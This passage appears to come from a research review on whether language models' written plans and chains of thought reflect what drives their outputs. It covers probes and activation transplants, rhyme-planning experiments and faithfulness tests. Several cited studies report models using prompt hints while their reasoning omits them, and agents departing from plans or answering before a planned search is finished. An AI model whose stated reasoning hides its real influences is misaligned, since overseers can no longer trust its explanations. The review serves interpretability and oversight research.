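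Giving these agents a plan didn't reliably help them either. On the coding tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 38% of the time without a plan and 36% with one. When a program broke the task into subgoals and assigned them in order, the model's success rate rose to 44%. That program enforced the plan's structure, as did the one that added up rubric marks, so the result doesn't show that the model would follow the plan unaided.

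### Replaying a run without its plan

One explanation for departures from a plan is that its influence fades as results pile up. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, tested this in ALFWorld by asking an agent, early in each task, to list the actions it would take. They let the agent finish, then replayed the same actions and results to the model with the request and its answer removed. Before each action, they compared the model's hidden states in the two versions:

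contrast = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two hidden states

The contrast is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Before the plan, it was essentially zero because the histories were still identical. With Llama 3.1 70B, it averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. With the 8B version, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

Mehta and Datta caution that this does not measure the plan's content alone. The two histories also differ in length, token positions and conversation structure. Just before the first action, one history ends with a plan and the other with a result from the environment. Before the second, both end with the same action and result. Asking for a poem instead of a plan might therefore produce a similar drop. They list a placebo exchange of the same length among the controls still needed, since it would show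 how much of the contrast comes from the plan's content.

The replayed history can also contain parts of the plan. If the agent wrote "I have the mug, so next I should heat it", that sentence stays in the version that is supposed to have no plan. More fundamentally, the replay holds the earlier actions fixed, so it leaves out any influence the plan has through them. If the plan sends the agent to the kitchen and it then sees a microwave, the plan has shaped the next action even if the model no longer needs to read it. A small contrast therefore doesn't mean that the agent has stopped following its plan.

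The contrast does not always shrink. In an exploratory test of Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, it grew to about 0.13 over the run. In 31 Llama runs that a judge model rated as poorly aligned with their plans, the contrast usually fell below 0.05 before the first departure from the plan, on average 4.5 steps earlier. This is weak evidence that the shrinking causes departures, because the contrast shrinks quickly in Llama runs generally.

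### Putting the plan back

To test whether agents fail because the plan has faded, Mehta and Datta restored it for agents that had lost most of their history, as happens when a long task outgrows the model's context. With the full history, Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 85 of 150 runs. It succeeded in 33 when the program kept only the system instructions and the four latest messages, in 31 when the program also kept the plan, and in 37 when the program repeated the plan in reminders.

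The agent did worse without its history, and the plan did not make up for the loss. But an agent with no record of where it saw the mug can't easily follow an instruction to heat it, so the test doesn't show that the plan is useless to an agent that still has the rest of its history. The most relevant comparison would remove only the plan and keep the observations. In a separate experiment on 30 tasks, repeatedly putting the plan back into the context changed the number of tasks solved by at most one.

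The coding study, by contrast, found that repeating the standard plan every five steps increased success for all four models. Its agents kept their histories, and the tasks were different, so the results don't necessarily conflict. However, DeepSeek-V3's compliance score rose by only 0.02. The study describes the other models' compliance as similar to before, but DeepSeek-R1's score on unfixed issues fell from 0.72 to 0.42.

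### Departures with a good reason

The compliance score treats a skipped phase the same way whether the agent forgot it or found it impossible. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to separate these cases. Their Goal-Plan-Action framework gives each of several judge models a different question. One rates the quality of the plan and another rates how well the agent followed it, from 0 to 3.

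For the top rating, the agent must explicitly justify any departure from its plan, and the cause must be an unforeseen external factor. If the agent revises its plan, the judge then compares its actions with the new version. An agent could therefore score well by rewriting its plan to match whatever it does next. The judge of plan quality guards against this by checking whether the results just before the revision justified it and whether the new plan deals with the problem.

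Suppose an agent plans to reproduce a crash, patch the code and rerun the test, but finds that the test needs a database it can't reach. It reports the error, revises its plan to trace the fault by reading the code, and follows the new plan. This departure is justified. It would be unjustified if the test could have run but the agent patched the code without trying the test and gave no reason. In a real case that Jia and colleagues cite, an agent planned to check every page of a list of papers for a particular author and word, but gave a final answer before finishing the search.

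GPT-5 mini's habit of skipping reproduction on easy bugs falls between these cases. A bug report that already pinpoints the fault may be a good reason to skip reproduction, but an agent that read the report before writing its plan could have foreseen this. If a developer instead wrote one plan for all bugs, the plan couldn't have taken the report into account. The judge therefore needs to know who wrote the plan and what they knew at the time.

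The judge's instructions are also inconsistent, because they allow justified departures but later require any omission of a required step to be counted as a failure. Even so, the judge's ratings matched a human's in 86% of 59 runs by a research agent, after the two middle ratings were merged. The judge caught 58 of the 65 departures that human annotators had marked as errors. Only about half of the errors it flagged were on the annotators' list, but Jia and colleagues found that the list was incomplete.

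An agent's stated reason may not be the real one. To test it, one could replay the run up to the departure and change only the result that the agent gave as its reason:

response to the result = p(agent leaves the plan | unexpected result) − p(agent leaves the plan | expected result)

Suppose an agent skips reproduction in 80% of runs when the database is unavailable. If it also skips reproduction in 75% of runs when the database works, the missing database explains very little of the skipping. If it does so in only 5% of runs when the database works, the agent was responding to the database being unavailable.

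## What hidden states hold that the plan leaves out

The tests described so far compare a plan with the text that follows it. Whether the plan is complete depends on what the model has already determined just before the first word of the text, which may include things the plan doesn't mention.

### What a hidden state can and cannot add

Suppose a user gives a model a budget and twelve orders, each with a quantity and a unit price, and asks for a short report. The model's outline has three items: total spending, comparison with the budget, and next steps. The orders and budget determine whether the report will show an overspend, but the outline doesn't include that result. The model may already have done the calculation by the last token before the report begins.

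Since the model computes its hidden state from the input and the plan alone, seeing it would tell nothing new to someone who had both and unlimited time. In information theory, I(A; B | C) is how much A reveals about B to someone who already knows C. Here

I(hidden state; overspend | input, plan) = 0

I(hidden state; overspend | plan) ≥ 0

If the model always picks the most probable token, the input and the plan also determine every word of the report. Nothing could then count as missing from the two of them together, and every plan would pass the test. The useful comparison is therefore with the plan alone. (If the program draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the hidden state can contain only the model's leanings, because the draws come later.)

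However, a person who checks an outline often also has the request, including the orders, but not the total. Hewitt and colleagues' usable information takes this into account because it measures how much the hidden state helps a predictor of limited ability, such as a linear probe. A linear probe can't multiply quantities by prices if it is given only which words are in the request, but it can read the total from the hidden state if the model has already calculated it. Calculation can therefore increase usable information, even though no processing can increase information in the ordinary sense.

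Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) object to probes in *Internal Planning in Language Models* because a probe's score can rise even where the true amount of information can't have. This is a good objection if the goal is to measure the total information in a hidden state. But someone reviewing a plan wants to know whether the model has already worked out something the reviewer hasn't, and the rise in the probe's score is what matters for that purpose.

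### Predicting a response from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tried to predict six properties of a response from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The two structural properties were the length of the response and the number of steps in a maths solution. The two content properties were which animal would appear in the next sentence of a story and which multiple-choice option the model would choose after a short explanation. The last two were whether the model would answer a hard question correctly and whether it would correctly agree or disagree with a factual claim.

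The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. Dong and colleagues trained them on 60% of the responses, tested them on another 20%, and reported the score for the best language-model layer and probe size. The eight language models had about 7 or 8 billion parameters each and came in pairs, one trained only to predict text and the other also trained to follow instructions. For the instruction-trained models, the probes' predictions of response length and number of steps correlated strongly with the actual values. On the other four tasks, the probes did better than random guessing with both kinds of model. They also worked, though less well, on a dataset for the same task that they weren't trained on.

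Random guessing is a weak baseline because the prompt alone can suggest how long the answer will be. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?", for example, invites a long answer. Garg's floor would here be the score of a probe that sees only the words of the prompt. Without that score, nobody can tell how much of the result reflects work the model had already done. The probes' success on new datasets makes it less likely that they learned a quirk of one dataset, but long maths problems may need more steps in any dataset. The probe that predicts whether an answer will be correct may simply detect hard questions, since a model doesn't decide whether its answer will be correct.

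Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later points in the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this pattern as a global plan followed by a phase of local, word-by-word writing. But they had trained the probes earlier and reused them at each point, so the model may have kept the same information in the middle in a form these probes couldn't detect.

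One of their comparisons comes close to involving an explicit plan. They asked models to estimate the length of an answer in tokens and then write the answer. Estimates from models trained only to predict text barely correlated with actual lengths, and most instruction-trained models did only slightly better and far worse than the probes. The hidden states therefore contained usable information about length that the written estimates lacked. However, they compared the estimates with answers from a separate run, in which the models had given no estimate. The result shows that the estimates poorly predicted what the models would otherwise write. It does not show that the models ignored the estimates once they had written them.

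### Decoding the next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the whole paragraph a model was about to write from its hidden states. They saved the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B at the break between two paragraphs and turned them into text in two ways. In the first, they gave a fresh copy of the model a nearly blank prompt, replaced the hidden states at its paragraph break with the saved ones, and let it write. In the second, they trained a linear map from the hidden states to a vector that a separate program could decode into text. They compared the results with the paragraph the model had written next.

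| Source of the text | Similarity to the real paragraph | Related subject or closer (%) | At least moderate overlap in detail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 4 | – |
| Blank prompt plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 | – | 17 |
| Hidden states moved to a blank prompt | 0.43 | 43 | 15 |
| Linear map and decoder | 0.55 | 76 | 3 |
| Rewritten with the full context | 0.82 | 99 | 79 |

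The first column of figures compares vectors that represent the texts, and the figures in the other two columns come from a judge model. Pochinkov and colleagues describe the result as equivalent to a lookahead of 5 to 10 tokens. The linear map usually recovered the subject but very little detail. Moving the hidden states failed more often but sometimes recovered specific facts.

They also tried to predict an outline of the whole text from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The model had written no outline, so another model extracted one from each finished text. The predicted outline's subject was at least moderately similar to that of the extracted outline in 54% of cases, but the two shared at least minimal detail in only 24%. Either the hidden states of this small model didn't yet contain the outline when it started writing, or the linear map couldn't recover it.

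The paragraph results are hard to interpret, mainly because the next paragraph usually has the same subject as the last one. A hidden state that recorded only "this article is about volcanoes" would score well. The plain LSTM's hidden states likewise revealed much of a document's topic without containing any decision about what came next. The comparison with revealed tokens doesn't rule this out, because the fresh copy isn't given the article, and an opening such as "Another important factor is the" doesn't indicate that the subject is volcanoes. This may be why the linear map beat even ten revealed tokens on subject, by 76% to 51%, but did much worse than five revealed tokens on detail. A better baseline would be a model that predicts the next paragraph from the previous one.

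Another experiment avoids the problem by forcing the topic to change. Gemma-2-9B wrote pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, and Pochinkov and colleagues moved hidden states from tokens around the break into a blank prompt. Averaged over 20 pairs, the resulting text's similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 for states from just before the break, 0.48 for those at the break and 0.65 for those after it. The hidden state at the break therefore holds information about the second paragraph, not just the first. The model also seems to have prepared the second topic only when it was needed.

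But the researchers had chosen the topics. In a related experiment, the prompt asked for 50 words on cleaning a house and then 50 on either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. That prompt is itself a two-item plan. Finding information about monster trucks in the hidden state at the break between the two passages is good evidence that the model tracks its place in the plan, but not that the hidden state holds anything the plan leaves out.

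### Changing a rhyme before the line begins

Rhyming couplets are useful for causal tests because the last word of the second line has to fit the first line, and a writer who wants it to sound natural has to prepare for that word. The best-known study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one of its main examples, as described in *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had trained a second network to break the model's activity into more interpretable components. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found components that corresponded to "rabbit".

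When they suppressed those components, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the ending changed too, since "like a starving" would not suit "habit". When they inserted a component for "green", the model ended the line with that word, although it doesn't rhyme. This is strong evidence of an unstated decision in these cases, but there were only a few of them, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the model is closed.

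Maar and colleagues used a simpler intervention on 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines that ended in each of ten rhymes, averaged the hidden states at the end of the lines for each rhyme, and subtracted:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for new rhyme − average for old rhyme)

They then added this vector to the hidden state of a single token at the end of a new first line. For a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B's usual second line was "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", the model wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often with steering as the old one did without it.

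Maar and colleagues tested whether the coming rhyme influences the middle of a couplet's second line. They removed the first line and the final word, then had the model fill in that word. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. The couplet's subject could explain part of this, because "sing" suits a line about birds regardless of the rhyme. Steering is a better test because it changes the target rhyme while the first line stays the same, and they report that it affected the intermediate words too. They conclude that unstated planning is universal in language models, even at 1 billion parameters.

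### Decision or rhyme word?

A model can also produce a rhyme without planning it. It can generate most of the second line, then attend to the last word of the first line and generate a word that rhymes with it. Steering the hidden state at the end of the first line would change the rhyme in this case too, because it alters the information the model uses to produce it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated the two possibilities by intervening at the rhyme word and at the line break that follows it. They ran a model on one couplet, saved the hidden state at one of these positions, and put it in the same position in a second couplet with a different rhyme. In one pair, the first lines ended in "fright" and "fear". When they replaced the hidden state at "fright" with the one from "fear", the model completed the second line as "and hoped that someone would appear". They made this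 replacement in one of the earliest layers, where the hidden state still mostly represents the word itself, so it amounted to little more than changing the input.

The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they replaced the hidden states at one position in every layer.

| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word (%) | Replaced at the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
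| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

The line break had a clear effect in only one of the 14 models, Gemma-3-27B. At around layer 30 of that model, the rhyme word's influence dropped and the line break's rose, as if the rhyme had moved from one token to the next. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens. The test used only five pairs of couplets, so the 67% is uncertain. However, their version of the steering experiment gave the same contrast between the three largest models. Blank hidden states, or ones from an unrelated sentence, almost never produced the new rhyme, so disturbing the hidden states can't by itself explain the results at the rhyme word.

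In the largest Qwen and Llama models, linear probes could also predict the final rhyme much better from the hidden state at the line break than from the hidden states after it. But replacing that hidden state had almost no effect, so the models didn't depend on the rhyme information in it, presumably because the rhyme word was still available. From the probes alone, one would have concluded that all three of the largest models were planning.

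### Does the rest of the line prepare for the word?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that the word "planning" should apply only if a hidden representation meets two conditions. It must cause the model to write a particular later word (forward planning), and it must cause the model to write earlier text that prepares for that word (backward planning). Their simplest test uses a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant".

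Of the Qwen-3 models Hanna and Ameisen tested, only those with at least 14 billion parameters reliably chose "an", while the smallest always chose "a". Like Lindsey and colleagues, they broke the models' activity into components, and they found some that represented "accountant" before the model chose the article. Switching these off made "an" less likely. Boosting them to five times their usual strength made "an" much more likely in cases where the model had got it wrong. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models could choose by default.

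Smaller models failed even though they could work out the later word. In a similar test about animals leaving a group, they calculated the right number but didn't use it to choose the verb, so they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the components for the old rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a new one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter model produced the ordinary rhyme about 60% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed more than random sampling would explain, but the new words didn't lead up to the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word and had the model finish the line again with the intervention still in place, it was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the altered ones.

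The models' internal workings suggest why. Partway through the second line, the models detected that the line was about to end and retrieved the rhyme from the end of the first line. They had a component for a specific word slightly earlier in only a minority of couplets. For example, a component for "night" helped produce the whole phrase "in the night".

The two studies used different tests, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Maar and colleagues' conclusion. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while they tested the altered words, which may have hidden a small contribution from those words. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a slight tendency could show up. Most plausibly, many models prepare weakly for a rhyme, but few depend on that preparation. Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning increased with model size,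 so models much larger than these may plan more.

### Ordinary text and unused options

Ma and Rui also looked for planning in general text. They had models continue passages from a large mixed collection and trained linear probes to predict the token a set number of places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, probes at every layer of the three largest models did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency. The final word of a couplet also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes predicted it far better, with no more training texts.

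This is good evidence that models don't look ahead in every sentence, but it doesn't rule out looser plans. A model's hidden states may encode that the next paragraph will be about costs without encoding which word comes eighth, and a probe for exact tokens would miss this.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoided probes for their main results. They compressed all the hidden states from the prompt into one of 256 codes, and the hidden state from which the model chose each later token into one of 64. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information between them:

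I(A; B) = sum over all pairs of p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

If the codes were unrelated, p(a, b) would equal p(a) × p(b) for every pair, and the sum would be zero. The researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks. In one task, the model continued strings of symbols that obeyed a grammar, and the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. In another, the model had to find a path through a network of points. The mutual information stayed high for later points in this task, and on short paths it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first. The researchers suggest that the model was working backwards from the goal.

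The researchers don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they compare values only within a task because compression discards much of what the hidden states contain. They also tested probes, but report that the scores depended heavily on the target's complexity and didn't reliably track the true amount of shared information, even in simple settings. The probe results therefore neither confirm nor refute their account. On natural text, they measured only which earlier hidden states were informative about the next choices, and the most recent ones were the most informative.

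Each path-finding problem had two correct paths and a decoy that led elsewhere. When the model wrote one correct path, its hidden states also contained information about the other. They contained 7.6 times as much information about this unused path as about the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on longer ones. A hidden state can therefore contain an option that the model worked out but never used. If a probe finds a recommendation in the hidden state before a report begins, the model may have decided to include it or may only have recognized it as a possibility.

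### Holding the plan fixed

Apart from the prompts with two topics, these experiments mostly involved no explicit plan. They show that models can settle some things without stating them, but not whether models do so when an outline is meant to cover the text. A model with an outline in its context might settle less in advance, because the outline already specifies the content, or more, because it can work out further details from the outline.

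One experiment by Hanna and Ameisen comes close to testing this. They repeated the animal task from Dong and colleagues, giving models the first sentence of a story and asking for a second that introduced a new animal. The instruction was the same every time and worked like a one-item plan that didn't specify the animal. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted which of four animals Llama-3 8B would introduce, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer, compared with about 0.25 for guessing.

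They then replaced the hidden states at that last token, in all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The new sentence contained the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases and kept the original animal in more than 70%. The information the probe had found therefore mostly did not determine the animal. Hanna and Ameisen doubt that the model had a plan, since a phrase like "a small, curious" would suit almost any animal. They also point out that the choice might depend on several features, which would all have to be changed to produce a different animal.

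However, the copied hidden states covered only one token, and the model could still attend to the original first sentence. A fuller experiment would use a real outline and more than one transplant. Suppose 100 requests ask for an article about a planned car park for a residents' newsletter, and another 100 ask for an article on the same subject for the builder's investors. Every request includes the same outline, which lists the proposal, the cost and the reactions but doesn't specify whether the section on reactions opens with an opponent or a supporter.

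The first step is to generate the articles and see whether the input affects the choice of opening. If 80% of the newsletter articles and 20% of the investor articles open with an opponent, it does. The second step is to train a probe to predict the opening from the hidden state at the last token before the article. Because the outline never changes, the best prediction from the plan alone is the more common opening, which here is right half the time. A probe that was right 80% of the time would show a completeness gap of 30 points. But knowing only who the readers are also gives 80% accuracy, so the probe would have to do better than that.

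The third step is to copy hidden states between runs. The figures here are invented.

| Hidden states copied into the investor runs | Articles that open the reactions with an opponent (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Last token, from another investor run | 21 |
| Last token, from a newsletter run | 26 |
| Outline and last token, from another investor run | 22 |
| Outline and last token, from a newsletter run | 55 |

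The copies from other investor runs are controls. Compared with them, changing the last token has an effect of 5 points (26 − 21), while changing the hidden states for the whole outline as well has an effect of 33 points (55 − 22).

Because the model processes the outline after the request, its hidden states at the outline's tokens can reflect who the readers are, even though the outline's words are identical in every run. In this example, more than half of the 60-point difference between the groups would pass through those hidden states without appearing in the outline's words. An editor who checked the outline would see nothing unusual, and rewording it might change the article in ways that the words don't explain.

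Even if neither transplant had an effect, the outline could still be incomplete. The model might go back to the request when it reached the section on reactions, as most of the models in the couplet tests went back to the rhyme word. In that case, there would be no early decision that the outline could have included. The requests would also need to have the same number of tokens so that positions matched between runs, which they did not in Mehta and Datta's comparison of agents' hidden states.

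Transplanting hidden states from a newsletter run carries over everything about that run, including the tone and the intended reader. If the whole article turned into one for residents, that could be the only reason it opens with an opponent. To isolate the choice of opening, the experimenter could copy hidden states between two newsletter runs, one that opened with an opponent and one with a supporter, and check that the rest of the article stayed much the same.

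## How tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness compare

A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, resembles an explicit plan in that it comes first, people can read and edit it, and they often assume it controls what follows. A large literature tests this assumption. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. The answer must therefore depend on the reasoning, and the reasoning must include every important influence on the answer. Tests of plans treat these two requirements separately.

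### Early tests

Two studies from 2023 set the pattern for much of the later work. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, interfered with the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning was short, about four sentences on average, and they changed it in four ways:

1. They cut it off after each sentence and asked for the answer.
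2. They put a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there, and asked for the answer.
3. They reworded the beginning and let the model continue.
4. They replaced all of it with dots.

For the cuts and the mistakes, they plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original reasoning remained, and used the area above the curve as the score. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

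| Task | Accuracy without / with reasoning (%) | Score for cuts | Score for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 / 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 / 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 / 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 / 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied on its reasoning for algebra but hardly at all for school science questions, which it could answer without reasoning. The LogiQA row shows that answers can depend on reasoning even when it doesn't make them more accurate. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not raise accuracy, and rewording the reasoning hardly changed accuracy. The benefit of reasoning therefore came from its content, not from the extra computation allowed by a longer text or from information hidden in the exact wording.

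Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. They had expected this, because a more capable model can answer confidently without reasoning more often.

The other study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin, Michael and colleagues, biased the prompt and did not alter the reasoning. According to Lanham and colleagues, the worked examples in the prompt favoured a particular answer. The model's answers followed this bias, but its reasoning gave a different explanation and didn't mention the examples.

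### Matching the tests to tests of plans

| Test of reasoning | Closest test of a plan |
|---|---|
| Compare the conclusion of the reasoning with the answer | Agreement |
| Cut the reasoning off | Delete part of the plan |
| Put in a mistake | Edit response |
| Reword the reasoning or replace it with dots | Placebo plan |
| Bias the prompt and look for an admission | Completeness |

The test that adds mistakes corresponds only loosely to edit response, because Lanham and colleagues counted any change of answer. In one of their examples, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The mistake changed 24% to 20%, which makes the result 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so no available answer followed from the mistake. The mistake clearly had an effect, though, since the model chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

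Faithfulness also matches completeness only loosely, because a complete plan only has to include the model's decisions, while reasoning is supposed to include the reasons for them. But the biased prompt has an advantage over the probes used to look for missing decisions, because the experimenter planted the influence and doesn't have to search the hidden states for it.

The same method would work for outlines. Suppose a model writes 100 reports on two ways to renovate a school, and 40 recommend the second. The experimenter adds "The head teacher has always liked the second option" to the request, and now 70 do. The added sentence has changed the recommendation in about 30 reports. If the outline entry is still just "Recommendation", it omits a decision that depends partly on the request. If the entry is "Recommend the second option", it includes the decision but not its cause. That entry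 would be enough for an editor who wants to control the report, but not for a governor who wants to know why the model recommended that option.

### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested models trained to reason at length by putting six kinds of hint into their prompts, with some hints right and others deliberately wrong. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to the team's forum post of the same title.

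Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not describe current ones, and they also depend on the test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used exam questions with cues in the prompt and found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary DeepSeek model. Training to reason therefore seems to help. However, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the rate only at first, and it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*.

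The Anthropic team noted that the models didn't need to reason to do these tasks. If a prompt gives the answer away, a model can write almost any reasoning and still copy the answer. A hint test therefore shows more about what written reasoning can omit than about how a model solves a problem it has to work through.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the conclusion that reasoning is unfaithful if it fails to mention a hint. It replaces such reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depended on the reasoning. The dispute is partly about the word "faithful", since this test measures whether the answer depends on the reasoning, while the hint test looks for omissions from it. Reasoning can pass one test and fail the other, just as an outline can determine every section it lists and still omit the recommendation.

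### Ignoring, correcting or carrying forward a changed step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked more closely at what a model does after someone changes a step. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step early, midway or late in the reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. It could then do one of three things:

- ignore the change, continuing as if the step were still right
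- correct it, pointing out the error and then recovering
- carry it forward, building on the error and giving a wrong answer

The table shows how accurate each model was without interference and how often it carried a change forward.

| Questions | Gemma-2 9B, accuracy / carried forward (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy / carried forward (%) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, accuracy / carried forward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
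| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.5 / 3.9 | 55.3 / 12.4 | 38.5 / 5.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8 / 22.3 | 40.8 / 62.8 | 52.4 / 2.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 57.9 / 40.9 | 40.1 / 65.5 | 20.2 / 16.8 |

Gemma and Llama carried more errors forward on questions that were harder for them. Jia and Mu conclude that reasoning doesn't affect the answer on easy tasks, which the model can solve without it, and begins to matter near the limit of the model's ability.

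The same pattern could have arisen because the researchers made different kinds of changes to different datasets. On GSM8K, they altered numbers and operators, while elsewhere they inserted claims such as a confident statement that a wrong option was right. They therefore tried similar numerical changes on harder arithmetic, and Gemma carried 64.5% of them forward, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K. The confident claims had little effect when adapted to GSM8K (6.5%). The rate also varied between exam subjects with the same format, from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

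This is good evidence that the task matters more than the kind of change. Jia and Mu also report that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains. But the model ranks difficulty mainly by dataset, so that figure includes the effects of other differences between the datasets too. The size of the effect is also uncertain. When people checked a random sample by hand, they found errors carried forward in 24% of Gemma's puzzle answers, compared with 44% using the automatic labels. The order of the three datasets stayed the same.

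The distilled DeepSeek model, which learned from a reasoning model, carried few errors forward on any dataset, even though it was often less accurate than the others. Jia and Mu suggest that its training taught it to check its own work, but they didn't test this directly. They also kept only the model's longer answers, which changed the mix of questions.

Ignoring is harder to distinguish from correcting. The judge model labelled between 4% and 89% of Gemma's remaining cases as ignored, depending on the instructions Jia and Mu gave it. Two people who labelled 500 cases agreed on 97% of them, so the distinction is workable, but it needs a precise definition. The judge's original instructions had led it to count too many corrections.

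### Recovery and doubt

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that reasoning models recovered much more reliably. They interrupted the reasoning of nine open models with wrong steps, invented facts, random characters, Wikipedia passages and the start of reasoning about another subject. They also tried two harmless changes, a correct step written by another model and a paraphrase. Each model then continued eight times. In most conditions, the majority of a model's attempts were correct on nearly every problem. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after up to five wrong steps, separated by some of their own reasoning.

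The result fits Jia and Mu's better than it seems, because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models could solve. Their measure also combines two of the three outcomes, since it counts a model as recovering whether it ignores an error or corrects it. They treat recovery as a success, but the same behaviour would score close to zero on a test of edit response.

The paraphrase caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, even though it kept the meaning. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". That share rose after most interruptions, but in paraphrased reasoning it fell to about 7% and stayed low as the model continued. Seven of the nine models then wrote shorter reasoning, while the other two wrote more than three times as much as before. Adding "Wait" after an interruption improved recovery, particularly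 when the interruption introduced an unrelated subject. This supports the idea that expressions of doubt lead models to check their work.

Lanham and colleagues found almost no effect of paraphrasing, probably because their model wrote a few plain sentences and did little checking. A paraphrase is therefore not always a neutral control, either for reasoning or for the image generators' plans.

### Does the conclusion fit the model's reaction?

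Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, scored corrections differently. They inserted a step that either relabelled the answer options, so that A became B and so on, or added an error to the option the model had chosen. A model passed if it explicitly rejected the step and kept its original conclusion, or if it didn't reject the step and changed its conclusion, so a model that returned to its original conclusion without comment failed.

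The six models' conclusions fitted their reactions to the inserted step in 46% to 58% of cases on hard science questions and 49% to 68% on easier factual questions. The models did better when the step was worded as a second look at the problem than when it looked like ordinary progress. *RFEval* (2026) suggests that models silently undo errors in problems that require a derivation because they must repair the error to complete the derivation, but don't have to mention the repair.

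Xiong and colleagues also changed the end of the reasoning by adding either a bare statement that another option was correct or a short argument for it. They then checked whether the final answer matched the new ending. On the hard questions, a 32-billion-parameter model's answer matched in 41% of cases, averaged over several versions of the test. For a model trained from it with further reinforcement learning, the figure was 30%. On the factual questions, the figures were 82% and 50%.

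The researchers conclude that this training makes models less responsive to their reasoning, which limits how far people can control them by editing it. That limit matters, but a model that rejects an unsupported last sentence after pages of argument for another answer may be reasoning well. Like the tests that insert a false entry in a rubric or code trace, this one doesn't distinguish stubbornness from good judgement.

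### Changes with a known target

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) uses a task in which each changed reasoning step implies one particular answer. The prompt lists relations between made-up names, and the model has to follow a chain of two to six relations, stating each name it reaches. The prompt also contains the facts needed to continue from the new name when a stated name is replaced, so a changed answer counts only if it is the one the replacement implies.

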